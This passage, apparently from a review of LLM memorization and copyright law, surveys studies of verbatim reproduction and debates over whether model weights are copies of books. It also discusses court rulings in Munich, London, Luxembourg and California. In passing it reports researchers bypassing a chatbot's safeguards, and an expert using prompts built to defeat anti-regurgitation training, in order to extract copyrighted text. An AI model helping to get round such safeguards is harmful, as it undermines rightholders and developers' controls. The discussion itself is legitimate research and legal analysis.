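The experiments described so far all set out to make a model reproduce its training data. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured how much models reproduce when users aren't trying to extract anything. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 everyday prompts, such as requests for a travel blog post, a recommendation letter or a tutorial. They then searched ten terabytes of web text for passages of at least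 50 characters that matched the models' answers exactly. These passages made up from about 7% (Gemini) to 15% (Claude 3 Opus) of the text the models produced.

A 50-character match is only eight or nine words long, much shorter than the 50 tokens used in extraction studies. Some matches are distinctive, such as "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", which appears on only a handful of web pages. Others are stock phrases like "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". The researchers tried to separate the two by asking for news articles about real events from before and after the models' training. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so memorization contributes a good deal, but roughly half of that overlap would probably have occurred without it.

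Human writers also repeat existing phrases, though less often. Aerni and colleagues compared the models with people who had written short stories, explanations and film reviews for the same tasks. For all three kinds of writing, the median human text contained no 50-character match with web text. Film reviews still averaged over 7% matching text because some reviewers had plagiarized. Of the 135 human reviews that overlapped with web text by at least 80%, 122 were copies of other reviews.

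Long matches are much rarer. About 2.5% of the models' answers contained a run of 100 characters that also appeared online, and about 0.01% contained a run of 1,000. At that rate, a million similar answers would include around 100 with a run of 1,000 characters. The longest matches included 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes and 1,024 characters of code for setting up a web server. Most of the longest matches contained code, even though none of the tasks was specifically about programming. This material is closer to the freely copyable text in the second test case than to the novel in the first, although code and Wikipedia articles can both carry licence conditions.

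Both sides of the *New York Times* dispute can use these results. Innocent requests can also lead to regurgitation, but long passages are rare.

How rare they are in practice remains uncertain. The researchers chose the prompts themselves, and overlap varied greatly with the type of request. It averaged more than 27% for encyclopedia-style articles, and creative writing had between a third and a tenth as much overlap as explanatory writing. To check their selection, the researchers also analyzed about 73,000 real conversations from two public collections and found similar rates of short overlap, but those conversations involved older models. The web text they searched ended in March 2022 and lacked any private sources that developers had used, so the search would have missed some copying. A better estimate would require the usage logs of the large chatbot services and an agreed way to tell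 a memorized passage from a common phrase.

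## Whether a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it

Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book, which raises the question of whether its weights are legally a copy of the book. If they are, Meta made that copy by training the model, and everyone who downloads the weights makes another, even if no user ever reads a sentence of the novel. If the weights only hold information that someone could turn into a copy, the model itself probably does not infringe, though its output may. American courts had not yet faced the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote about it in 2026.

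Under American law, the argument that the model is a copy runs as follows:

1. A model can output a long passage of a book that was not in the prompt, so its weights must encode the passage.
2. The weights sit on a drive or a chip, which is a lasting material object.
3. US copyright law counts as a copy any material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can reproduce it, including "with the aid of a machine or device".
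4. A drive that holds the model is therefore a copy of the book.

Critics challenge the first step. The second is hard to dispute because a model's weights stay the same from one use to the next. The third does not specify when a novel, and not just a set of weights, counts as fixed.

### The case for calling the model a copy

Cooper and Grimmelmann start from their definition of memorization. They say a model has memorized a particular piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial part of that data.

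The first part of the definition makes memorization a property of the model, not of researchers' current skill. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare the model to the papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in 79 CE. The scrolls held their texts all along, though scholars have only recently managed to read some of them, using tomography and machine learning. The second part sets no particular measure of closeness, because images, music and text need different ones. The third excludes small fragments. The fourth separates memorization from what a model learns from many examples, such as the usual length of a cat's whiskers.

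To connect this technical definition to copyright, they rely on the Copyright Act's definition of "copies" as objects "from which the work can be perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated". They read this as a functional test, under which an object is a copy of a work if one can get enough of the work back out of it. A Blu-ray disc of *Barbie* is a copy of the film because a player can show it. If the owner transfers the film to a drive in another format and a lower resolution, the drive is a copy too. The disc is a copy even though nobody can see the film by looking at it, so it should not matter that nobody can read a novel by looking at a model's weights.

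In 1908 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the perforated rolls of a player piano were not copies of the music, because they were part of a machine and were not made to be read. Congress brought the rolls under copyright the following year. The current Copyright Act accepts any method of fixing a work "now known or later developed".

A model differs from an ordinary file. A JPEG occupies its own portion of a drive, and standard software turns it into the same picture every time with no further information from the user. A model spreads what it has learned over many weights, each of which also contributes to other texts, and it has no index. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept these differences but consider them legally irrelevant, because the statutory definition depends on what people can get out of an object, not on how its contents are arranged.

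Cooper and Grimmelmann also consider an objection based on the wording of the Copyright Act. Section 503 lets courts impound infringing copies and, in a separate clause, the molds, master tapes, film negatives and other articles used to make copies. A model might belong only in the second clause, as a thing that makes copies but is not itself one. They reply that a negative or a master tape also meets the definition of a copy, and that no court would excuse someone who sold pirated negatives because they were not yet prints. The two clauses therefore overlap, so a model covered by the second could still be a copy under the first.

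The US Copyright Office went further in its 2025 report on AI training. According to Lemley and Cooper, its position is that because a model's weights exist in a lasting physical form, any work they contain is also a fixed copy. They add that the Office cited no case for this. The inference is also too quick, because the fact that the weights are fixed establishes only the second step of the argument. The dispute is over whether the weights "contain" a given book.

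Cooper and Grimmelmann do not say that a model which is a copy must infringe, though their conclusion may suggest it. A model that recites the King James Bible may be a copy of it, but anyone is free to copy that text, so the copy would not infringe. The same is true of the text of a standard licence that anyone may reproduce.

Their argument does not cover the other three non-novel cases. A phone number is a fact, which copyright does not protect even if a model has memorized it. The false accusation and the new story about a protected character do not count as memorization, though Cooper and Grimmelmann accept that resemblance to characters may matter for copyright. This leaves a gap in their argument, because copyright also protects well-developed characters. If a model is a copy of any protected expression that people can get out of it, a model that draws a recognizable Darth Vader on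 request might be a copy of the character even if it has not memorized any picture of him.

### Whether extraction proves that the text is in the weights

Haviv and colleagues dispute the first step. They agree that a trained model encodes information about its training data, but deny that recovering a text from a model shows that the model holds a copy. One reason is that people rely on what they already know about the training data to recover it. Cooper and colleagues extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* with prompts from *The Great Gatsby*. Getty Images, which sued the maker of Stable Diffusion, got the model to produce Getty's trademark by imitating the exact grammar and structure of Getty's own captions. Theoretical work also supports this objection. In one mathematical example, a model holds almost all the information in its training data, but only someone who already knows the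 data's statistical distribution can extract it.

The economist Tyler Cowen made a cruder version of this point to mock the *New York Times* lawsuit. He wrote that one could find the newspaper's lead article in a toothpick, given a suitable way of measuring its length and translating it into English. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that one could find any text this way, so the information must come from the instructions for measuring and translating. Similarly, a trivial program that returns whatever the user types can produce any text, but only because the user supplies it. Extraction from a language model is informative because it works for only some texts.

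Researchers can check this by giving the model equally helpful prompts from books it has never seen. In the matched-book test described earlier, both sets of prompts supplied real text, but the model reproduced long passages only from books in its training data. Prompting therefore doesn't explain where the words come from, but it is still a good reason to read coverage figures with care, since every prompt in those tests came from the book itself.

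Some of Haviv and colleagues' other comparisons concern access more than information. An encrypted PDF whose key nobody has contains as much information as the readable version, yet it is arguably not a copy of the document. They also mention a hard drive with a deleted file that a specialist could still reconstruct. In their account, courts dealing with earlier digital formats cared whether standard software could retrieve the work, whereas extracting text from a model is noisy and unreliable and takes deliberate effort.

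The encrypted file is a problem for a definition that includes methods not yet invented, because a key that someone might find later would make the file a copy today. Cooper and Grimmelmann could accept that result, given what they say about the scrolls. But the comparison fits the *Harry Potter* experiment badly, because anyone can download the weights, the decoding method is standard, and the "key" is "Mr. and Mrs. D". The comparison fits better where a tester needs 800 tokens of the original for each passage, or must first get past a chatbot's safeguards.

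Another comparison is with fMRI recordings of brain activity, from which researchers have reconstructed recognizable images of what people were looking at. The recordings evidently contain information about the picture, but Haviv and colleagues argue that this does not show that the brain contains a copy of it. The reconstruction software has learned what natural images look like and fills in what the signal lacks.

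Lemley and Cooper reply that the comparison fails because the software plays a different role in each case. A brain scanner yields only an indirect trace, which a separate system turns into a picture. In extraction, the model under study generates the text itself. The prompt affects whether memorized text appears in the output, but training put that text in the model. A decoding program does operate between the weights and the output, but it applies the same few rules to every book and contains none of *Harry Potter*. Lemley and Cooper are therefore right about where the text comes from, but this does not settle whether the legal word "copy" fits a text that a model has to generate token by token.

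Haviv and colleagues also emphasize the user's role in making a copy. In the *Cablevision* case, an appeals court held that subscribers, not the cable company, made the copies when they chose programs to record on the company's system. In *Netcom* (1995), a court declined to hold an internet provider directly liable for temporary copies that its system made automatically. By analogy, a model holds data from which a user may make an infringing copy through deliberate effort.

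Those decisions concern who is responsible for a copy, and they help a developer most when the copy is the output. The alleged copy in the weights was made during training, before the model had any users. Cooper and Grimmelmann draw a related contrast with video recorders. In 1984 the Supreme Court declined to hold Sony liable for what its customers recorded, but Sony sold its machines with no films in them, and they recorded every program equally well. A model that has memorized some books and not others differs in both respects. The idea of a deliberate act could still help developers, because Lemley and Cooper mention that a court might excuse the retention of a particular text if nobody decided to keep it.

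Haviv and colleagues allow that a model can be a copy. The nearest-neighbor algorithm, for example, classifies new items by comparing them with stored examples, so its parameters are the training data itself. Haviv and colleagues want a theory of extraction that works like a PDF reader, which has no prior information about the document it opens. Decoding a novel from its first few words comes close to that standard, much closer than prompting a model with half of every passage.

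### Fixation when the output varies

Even if a model's weights encode a novel, they are a copy of it only if the novel is "fixed" in them for more than a transitory time. Lemley and Cooper point out that the Copyright Act defines a work as fixed when someone embodies it "by or under the authority of the author", so that, read literally, no unauthorized copy could infringe. Courts have ignored this problem or failed to notice it. Lemley and Cooper conclude that the statute's wording cannot settle the question, and they turn to older technologies.

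The closest familiar comparison is a compressed file. A JPEG permanently discards some of a picture's detail, but lawyers would still call it a partial copy. A JPEG also produces the same picture every time, whereas a model with sampled decoding may return a memorized passage on one run and something else on the next, although its weights have not changed. Cooper and Grimmelmann doubt that this difference matters much. They imagine a jukebox that plays the chosen record half the time and otherwise just keeps the coin, but contains the record either way. They also need a minimum probability, because a program that prints random tokens has a tiny chance of printing any novel. They set it high enough to rule out coincidence.

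Video games are a closer comparison because their output varies. In the early 1980s, courts held that a game's display was fixed even though the sequence of images depended on the player, because much of what appeared on screen was the same every time the game was played. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), an appeals court held that new level files for an existing game infringed its copyright. The files contained none of the game's images, only instructions that made the game assemble its own images in new ways. Stored instructions can therefore be enough for infringement. But Lemley and Cooper note that a game draws on a fixed stock of images and rules, so a player cannot take a character to a place that the game does not contain.

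The game *No Man's Sky* generates a planet by algorithm, with some randomness, when the player arrives. No court has considered such a case, but Lemley and Cooper expect a court would find that the planet was not fixed in the game beforehand. The answer would be less obvious if a game built exactly the same planet on every visit, and a model that reproduces a novel under greedy decoding is more like that game.

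Microsoft Word contains every letter and punctuation mark in *Harry Potter*, but someone has to type in the whole book to get it out. Lemley and Cooper draw from this example a useful way to compare technologies, by how much information a person must supply to retrieve a work. Retrieving an ordinary file takes only its name or address, while Word, at the other extreme, requires the entire text. Retrieving *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B takes little more than a file name.

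From these comparisons they predict that American courts will adopt a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work if, and only if, someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. The answer then depends on the model and the book:

| What it takes to get the text out | Example | Is there a copy in the model? |
|---|---|---|
| A short prompt, with the same result every time | *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B | Probably |
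| One run of a deterministic search, though sampling would rarely succeed | Many passages with an extraction probability of about 0.1% | Probably |
| Hundreds or thousands of samples, where deterministic search fails | More weakly memorized text | Probably not |
| No significant part comes out after thousands of attempts | *Sandman Slim* | No, on present evidence |

In the first test case, the novel's opening chapter, the model is a copy of at least that chapter under both the functional test and Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition. It does not have to contain the whole book, because copying part of a work can infringe if that part includes more than a trivial amount of protected expression.

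Lemley and Cooper are least comfortable with the third row. Suppose that a passage appears once in 1,000 samples. They picture the model as a decision tree that branches at every token, with the passage at the end of one path. If the model "stores" that passage because it can generate it, then it also stores the other 999 outputs and every other text it could generate. That would be more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe, in a file that sometimes fits on a single computer. It seems more sensible to say that the model creates each output when someone asks for it, and that should include the one that infringes.

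But the 1,000 outputs are not equally likely. The memorized passage has a probability of one in 1,000, while each of the others may have had a probability of one in 100 million. If someone draws another 1,000 samples, the passage will appear once more on average, and the rest will be new. At those odds, the passage is 100,000 times as likely as any other output, and only training on the book explains why. Lemley and Cooper concede that it is "less clear" in such a case that the passage is not a copy. They still conclude that the law would probably not find one, because the model holds a set of ingredients and not the finished product.

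Their own example may belong in a different row of the table because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, beam search will tend to return such a passage on the first run. Lemley and Cooper accept that the legal answer will depend on the state of extraction research. This is awkward because a better algorithm could make a model file an infringing copy without changing its weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann avoid this problem by treating the copy as already present in the model, so that better methods only reveal it, but their approach makes developers responsible for text that nobody can yet retrieve.

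All of the 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized could count as a copy under a definition that accepts reconstruction by any means. A test of easy extraction would count at most about 17%, the share that beam search recovered. For this book, the difference may affect damages more than liability, since 17% of a novel is far more than a trivial amount. The choice of definition would matter more for a book that a model has memorized only weakly throughout.

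Cooper co-wrote both articles, and the later one narrows the claim made in the earlier one. In 2026, Cooper and Lemley agree that ruling out coincidence proves memorization, but they deny that it proves a lasting copy. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright suits, though he had no clients as of July 2026. Under the test they predict, some existing models would be copies of some well-known books, so the test would not simply favor such companies.

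### Copies that communicate nothing

Some scholars think copyright does not cover a copy in a model's weights, even if it is a copy in the physical sense. According to Haviv and colleagues, they include Oren Bracha, who argues that the focus on physical copying misses the expressive domain that copyright protects. Others hold that a reproduction that communicates nothing to anyone does not use the work "as a work". Matthew Sag and Jessica Litman, among others, argue for excluding "non-expressive" uses, such as text mining, where a computer processes a work but no person reads it. On this theory, a novel inside a model does not infringe copyright as long as it stays there, but an output that reproduces it for a reader might.

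Bracha describes training as extracting "meta-information" from works, meaning unprotected knowledge of how such works are made. Cooper and Grimmelmann respond that this description fails for memorization. If the weights held only general knowledge about novels, the model could not reproduce the exact wording of a particular novel.

This reply does not answer Bracha's other argument, which relies on merger, the doctrine that copyright law sometimes permits copying expression that is inseparable from an unprotected idea. Memorizing some expression might be lawful on the same ground, to the extent that a model must do so to learn general patterns. Haviv and colleagues cite mathematical results showing that even simple learning tasks can require a model to retain information about its training data. These results support Bracha only in part, because they do not show that the retained information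 has to be protected expression rather than facts. Cooper and Grimmelmann add a legal doubt, which is that merger may only limit what an author can protect, rather than excuse a defendant who copied protected material.

Lemley and Cooper sympathize with the theory as policy and would prefer a rule based only on output, but they do not think the theory describes current American law. Copyright protects unpublished letters, and an appeals court has upheld damages for unused copies of software. Courts have generally rejected the idea that a copy must communicate something to a person, and an object meets the statutory definition if a work can be "reproduced" from it, even if nobody ever perceives the work. One appeals court, however, remarked that merely storing material that no one could access is unlikely to infringe.

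### How a model that is a copy could still be lawful

Even if a court found that the model is a copy, the developer could still contest the case, first by arguing that the copying is trivial, or de minimis. This usually means that the defendant took very little, which might cover a model that has memorized one short passage of a book. Courts also consider how noticeable the copying is, and may excuse a film that briefly shows a work out of focus in the background, even if the whole work is in the shot. Lemley and Cooper suggest that memorized text might qualify in the same way if users cannot practically get it out of the model.

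This would extend the doctrine to a situation that no court has considered, and a study they cite found that de minimis arguments usually fail. The argument would also add little for text that takes thousands of samples to appear, since such text is probably not a copy under their functional test anyway. It would matter most where a book is easy to extract from the bare model but a deployed system's filters keep the text from users.

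The other defense is fair use, which American judges have mostly accepted for training language models. Lemley and Cooper think much of the same reasoning applies to a copy that merely remains in the weights. If the memorized text only influences how the model writes new and different things, the use is as transformative as the training was, and the effect on the market for the book seems similar. But a model is usually a commercial product or the basis of one, while a training dataset generally is not. Commercial purpose has carried more weight against defendants since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Warhol v. Goldsmith*.

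Cooper and Grimmelmann would rather courts rely on fair use than rule that no copy exists. They compare models to Google Books, which stores complete scans but shows searchers only snippets and withholds one page in every ten. Courts have often found it fair use to store expression on a computer without showing it directly to users. The defense also lets a judge consider facts that the definition of a copy leaves out, such as whether common prompts produce memorized text 5% or 50% of the time. A court that held that the weights contain no copy would have no reason to consider those facts when judging the model itself.

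## What courts have decided about memorization

Courts in Munich and London have ruled differently on whether a model contains copies of its training data. American judges decided the 2025 cases on fair use, so they did not have to answer that question. All of these are trial court decisions, and higher courts may change them.

| Case | Evidence that the model memorized the works | Is the model a copy? | What decided the case |
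|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI (Munich, 2025) | Passages of about 15 to 70 words from song lyrics | Yes | No exception covers memorized lyrics |
| GEMA v Suno (Munich, 2026) | Recovery of songs from the model | Yes | No exception applies |
| Getty Images v Stability AI (London, 2025) | None for the photographs at issue | No | The model never contained a copy |
| Bartz v Anthropic (California, 2025) | The judge assumed memorization | Assumed | Training was fair use, but keeping pirated books was not |
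| Kadrey v Meta (California, 2025) | At most 50 words and punctuation marks | Not considered | The authors did not prove market harm |

### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright by reproducing the lyrics both inside its models and in ChatGPT's answers.

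GEMA gathered its evidence by asking ChatGPT ordinary questions. According to the technology-law blog TechnoLlama, GEMA's lawyers turned off web search, so that ChatGPT could not look the songs up, and asked for the lyrics, chorus or first verse of a named song. They used GPT-4 and custom chatbots based on GPT-4o, which they had told to act as a "lyrics expert". ChatGPT returned the first three verses of "Über den Wolken", just over 70 words, and 25 consecutive words of "36 Grad". Other matches were as short as 15 words and came with invented text. The court counted the altered lyrics too, because the songs remained recognizable.

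Only the longest of these passages clearly passes the researchers' usual threshold of 50 tokens, or about 37 English words. But GEMA's prompts named the song without quoting it, while the tests on books mostly supplied half of each passage. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics, so the main alternative to memorization was coincidence. The court ruled that out because the matching text was too long and complex.

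In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik (2025) argues that such short fragments are poor evidence of a copy and that courts should require repeated extraction and longer passages. This is a fair criticism of the 15-word matches. Wyczik also infers that models cannot store entire works, based on Morris and colleagues' estimate that models can memorize 3.6 bits per parameter. This doesn't follow, because at that rate a model with a billion parameters could memorize about 450 megabytes. That is far less than its training data, but an average novel takes up less than a megabyte as plain text, so the model could hold hundreds of novels, far more text than the nine songs in GEMA's claim.

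German copyright law follows an EU directive that covers reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, explains that a reproduction is any physical embodiment of a work that can make the work perceptible to the human senses, if necessary with technical aids. The court found that the weights embody the lyrics because a prompt can bring the lyrics back out. It left open how memorization works. In the court's view, it did not matter whether the model "stores" lyrics or, as OpenAI put it, reflects patterns learned from all its training data. It also did not matter that ChatGPT works with probabilities and does not always give the same answer.

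This reasoning resembles Cooper and Grimmelmann's reading of American law, but it seems less demanding than the functional test that Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to use. The Munich court stressed how simple GEMA's prompts were, but it does not appear to have required extraction to be easy. Under its approach, a model that completes a novel's opening chapter from a few words contains a copy of that chapter, and the output is a second copy. Neither copy would support a copyright claim if the novel were in the public domain.

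OpenAI's main defense was the text and data mining exception. The court divided the life of a model into compiling the training data, training on it, and using the finished model. It accepted that the exception covers the copies a developer makes while compiling the data, and that a developer may extract information about language during training, such as syntax and relationships between words. But the court found that the models had memorized the lyrics themselves, which went beyond analysis and interfered with the songwriters' ability to exploit their work. It held that the exception's "clear wording" ruled out a more innovation-friendly reading (quoted in Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*).

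Commentators disagree about the scope of the ruling. Meese reads it to mean that the exception stops applying once training begins, while TechnoLlama reads it to exclude only memorized works from the exception. The passages that the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) translates favor TechnoLlama's reading, because the court accepted there that a developer may turn information about word choice and repetition into model parameters.

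Even the narrower reading could cause developers serious trouble. According to TechnoLlama, the court added that if the state of the art cannot prevent memorization, the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works. TechnoLlama objects that memorization does not always happen, and the experiments on books support this for most individual works. But few developers could meet the condition if it applies to the model as a whole. If it applies to each work separately, they would be liable for *Harry Potter* but probably not for *Sandman Slim*.

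The court also rejected the idea that songwriters had implicitly consented by letting their lyrics appear online. It reasoned that rightholders did not have to expect memorization, especially since OpenAI itself called it a rare error. Developers usually defend themselves by describing memorization as rare, but here that description counted against OpenAI.

Another argument may have a better chance on appeal. EU law allows countries to permit the incidental inclusion of a work "in other material", and the court held that the other material must itself be a work. Wyczik points out that the directive contains no such requirement, and that the French and German versions use similarly broad wording. OpenAI would still have to explain why lyrics are "incidental" in an answer when the user asked for them.

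OpenAI argued that the user is responsible for what ChatGPT writes. The court disagreed because OpenAI chose the training data, designed the models and ran them, while the users had typed only simple questions. It accepted that responsibility could shift to a user who provokes an infringing output. Someone who bypasses a chatbot's safeguards to extract a novel, as Ahmed and colleagues did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, might be such a user.

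The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and outputs, to disclose how much it had used the lyrics and earned from them, and to pay damages. Each violation of the order can cost up to €250,000. A filter can stop the outputs, and TechnoLlama reports that ChatGPT later refused a request for "Über den Wolken". But a filter alone leaves the lyrics in the weights, so it would not obviously satisfy the part of the order about the models. The judgment was not final when the court issued it, and Meese considered an appeal very likely.

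The court dismissed one of GEMA's claims, that ChatGPT violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them. The ruling therefore offers little help to a person falsely accused of a crime in a model's output, although that is a much more serious wrong than misquoting a song.

### GEMA v Suno

On 31 July 2026 the Munich court also ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose service generates music from short descriptions. *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from the Freelance, which is published by a branch of the British journalists' union, reports that the court found four kinds of infringement involving six compositions: copying the music for training in the United States, memorizing it in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and infringing through the songs the model produced.

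The judges compared the model to a JPEG and an MP3, as scholars of American law have done. The comparison is a good answer to the argument that weights hold only a mathematical approximation of the music, because an MP3 does too. It is less helpful for addressing the variation in a model's output.

The court also considered academic studies in which researchers had recovered training data from models. These studies make it hard to argue that generative models never retain their training data. But to show that Suno's model memorized these six compositions, the claimant needs evidence from that model itself. According to The Freelance, the court inferred the copying from the fact that one can get the original out of the model.

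The finding about offering the model may matter more than the comparison with MP3s. In the OpenAI case, the court had found that OpenAI communicated the lyrics to the public through ChatGPT's answers. If offering a model that has memorized a song is itself a communication to the public, a developer can be liable before any user has received the song. This would have especially broad consequences for developers of open-weight models, who distribute the weights to anyone who wants them.

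The court also ruled on Suno's training in the United States, for which it had to apply American law. It found infringement after a 30-page analysis of fair use. It also found that Suno had no lawful access to the songs, because the company had scraped them from YouTube by getting around its download restrictions. A developer that had bought its training material would be in a better position, so the ruling does not show that the Munich judges would reject fair use for all AI training.

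### Getty Images v Stability AI

On 4 November 2025, a week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London ruled on Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image model. Getty Images, a photo agency, had objected to the use of its pictures in training. Part of its case failed because the relevant acts had not taken place in the United Kingdom. Getty also argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country, a claim that did not depend on where the model was trained.

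The judge accepted the experts' account that an image model of this kind learns statistical patterns and does not store its training images. The training collection took up about 220 terabytes, roughly 64,000 times as much as the model's 3.44 gigabytes of weights, so the weights cannot contain all the images. But this ratio is an average and does not show whether the weights contain a particular photograph.

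The judge relied on more than file sizes. She accepted that models can memorize some material, such as watermarks that appear on many training images, but found "no evidence" that Stable Diffusion had memorized any of the copyrighted works in the case. According to Taylor Wessing, Getty had not alleged any such memorization. Getty would have needed a match like the one for the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, but with a picture whose copyright it could enforce.

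British law treats electronic storage of a work in any medium as copying, and the judge agreed that this includes storage in the cloud. She then held that an object cannot be an infringing copy if it has never contained a copy. An earlier decision, *Sony v Ball*, had treated a memory chip as an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a copy of Getty's pictures, so they were not an infringing copy, even though someone had copied the pictures elsewhere to train the model.

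The conclusion is hard to fault on that evidence. But the judge inferred from the model having learned patterns that it stored no works, and that does not always follow. If a pattern in the weights is specific enough to reproduce one photograph, the model has also retained that photograph. On Getty's evidence, she did not have to decide how British law treats such a case.

### Like Company v Google

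The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, could settle the question for all member states. Its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, began in Hungary. Like Company, which runs news websites, relies on an EU right related to copyright that protects press publishers against the online use of their publications, rather than claiming copyright in its articles.

The company's example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, describes what happened when a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarize it. Gemini wrote about a special pool, 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, and about critics of the plan. The article mentioned none of this. (A pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres, but Gemini gave its volume as 1,000.)

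The example is weak evidence of memorization. Gemini can fetch web pages while it composes an answer, so even an accurate summary could have come from the page rather than the weights. *Gemini chatbot does not memorize copyrighted articles, Google tells EU judges* (Preiss, 2026) reports that Google's lawyers denied at the March 2026 hearing that Gemini stores or reproduces protected articles.

On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the Hungarian court's two questions about training. Advocates General are independent advisers whose opinions do not bind the Court, though it often follows them. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (CJEU, 2026), one reason was that nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Szpunar also thought that training is not an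 "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use that the publishers' right covers.

Szpunar nevertheless gave his views on training for the sake of completeness. He thinks the text and data mining exception generally permits developers to train on protected works. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Szpunar reads the exception's first condition, lawful access, to mean that developers may not take works from obvious pirate sites or bypass technical protection. Under the second condition, an opt-out for online material has to be machine-readable. He accepts robots.txt, a file that gives instructions to programs that collect web pages, and would accept a website's terms of use if current programs can reliably interpret them.

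By contrast, the Munich court in the OpenAI case considered robots.txt too crude because it applies to whole sections of a website and not to individual works. The court accepted the reservation of rights that GEMA had published on its own site. If the Court of Justice adopts Szpunar's approach, rightholders who relied on similar notices may have to prove that a program could have interpreted them.

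*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) considers the trained model separately from the training process. Szpunar calls the part of the Opinion containing both discussions hypothetical and warns that some of his views there are provisional, so litigants should be careful about treating them as settled guidance on memorization.

The general rule that developers may train on protected works does not by itself contradict the Munich ruling. The judges also let developers compile training data under the text and data mining exception, but objected to the works that remained in the finished model. The exception lets developers keep copies only for as long as the mining requires. A developer can delete a training dataset after training, but memorized text stays in the weights for as long as the model exists. Someone who wants the exception to cover that text has to argue that the mining still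 requires it or that the weights contain no copy.

The Munich court had declined to refer its own questions to the Court of Justice, partly because it expected *Like Company* to clarify the law. If the Court of Justice follows Szpunar's advice, it will leave the training questions unanswered, and they will have to be resolved in another case. Its judges began deliberating on 3 November 2026, with no date set for the judgment.

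### Bartz and Kadrey

In June 2025, two federal judges in California held in separate cases that training language models on books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found the training lawful even though he assumed, for the purposes of his ruling, that Anthropic's models retained compressed copies of the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies, and he said the case would be different if it had.

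But Alsup held that storing pirated books, as Anthropic had done, was "inherently, irredeemably infringing", and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle the lawsuit, as *AIs can generate near-verbatim copies of novels from training data* reports. The unlawful copies were ordinary files in the company's library, so the settlement does not set a precedent for treating a model's weights as a copy.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta had given its Llama models additional training to stop them from outputting memorized text. An expert used prompts designed to defeat that training, but could not get any model to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books. Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books or "otherwise meaningfully access" them. He considered market effect the most important part of the fair use analysis, and the plaintiffs had offered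 no empirical proof of harm.

Researchers count an extraction as successful when the text is about 50 words and punctuation marks long. Judge Chhabria considered whether Llama could take the place of a book, and 50 words are almost nothing for that purpose. The Munich court instead considered whether the model held a protected part of a song's lyrics, and 25 words, a good part of a chorus, helped to prove infringement.

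Later research found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly a third of Coates's book. That figure includes passages the model would almost never produce, so it does not show that the judge was wrong about access. But it does mean that the expert's evidence showed only that the models regurgitated little, not that they had memorized little. The result would have been very different for the first *Harry Potter* book, whose author was not a plaintiff.

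### Why the rulings conflict

Taylor Wessing attributes the different outcomes in Munich and London mainly to proof. If GEMA had shown the Munich court only that OpenAI trained on the lyrics, with no matching output, the court would have had no basis for inferring memorization, and the claim about the models would probably have failed. Getty had no proof in London that its photographs had been memorized. This difference in evidence is enough to explain why GEMA won and Getty lost.

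The London judge in *Getty* attached importance to the finding that a model learns patterns and does not store images, while the Munich court considered that distinction irrelevant as long as the model could output the lyrics. Wyczik sees a disagreement over whether the technical form of the information is decisive, and The Freelance reports that the Suno ruling directly contradicted the one in *Getty*. That may overstate the conflict, because the Munich judges had evidence of recovered works and the London judge did not. A British case in which the claimant had a near-exact copy of a photograph from a model's output would show whether the two approaches lead to different results.

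The statutory definitions of copying matter less than one might expect, because each is broad enough to let a court count a memorized chapter as a copy. EU law covers reproduction in any form, British law covers storage in any medium, and American law covers any lasting object from which people can reproduce a work.

The exceptions to copyright make more difference, and Verfassungsblog (2025) also contrasts them. Under fair use, an American judge can assume that the model is a copy, as Alsup did, and still excuse the developer because of the purpose of the copying and its effect on sales. The Munich court had no such general defense to consider, so OpenAI was liable once the court found that the models contained the lyrics and that no specific exception applied. It was liable even though the same lyrics are on many websites, as TechnoLlama points out. In an American court, that would have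 been a reason to doubt that ChatGPT had cost the songwriters anything.

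## When an output infringes: substantial similarity against text matching

As of February 2026, no American court had ruled decisively on whether a generative model's output infringes copyright. Haviv and colleagues say this is largely because plaintiffs had not produced enough evidence of infringing outputs. A court that gets better evidence will probably compare the output with the original as courts already compare novels, films and software. Searching for matching text is a very different method, which can flag outputs that don't infringe and miss outputs that do.

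### How American courts compare works

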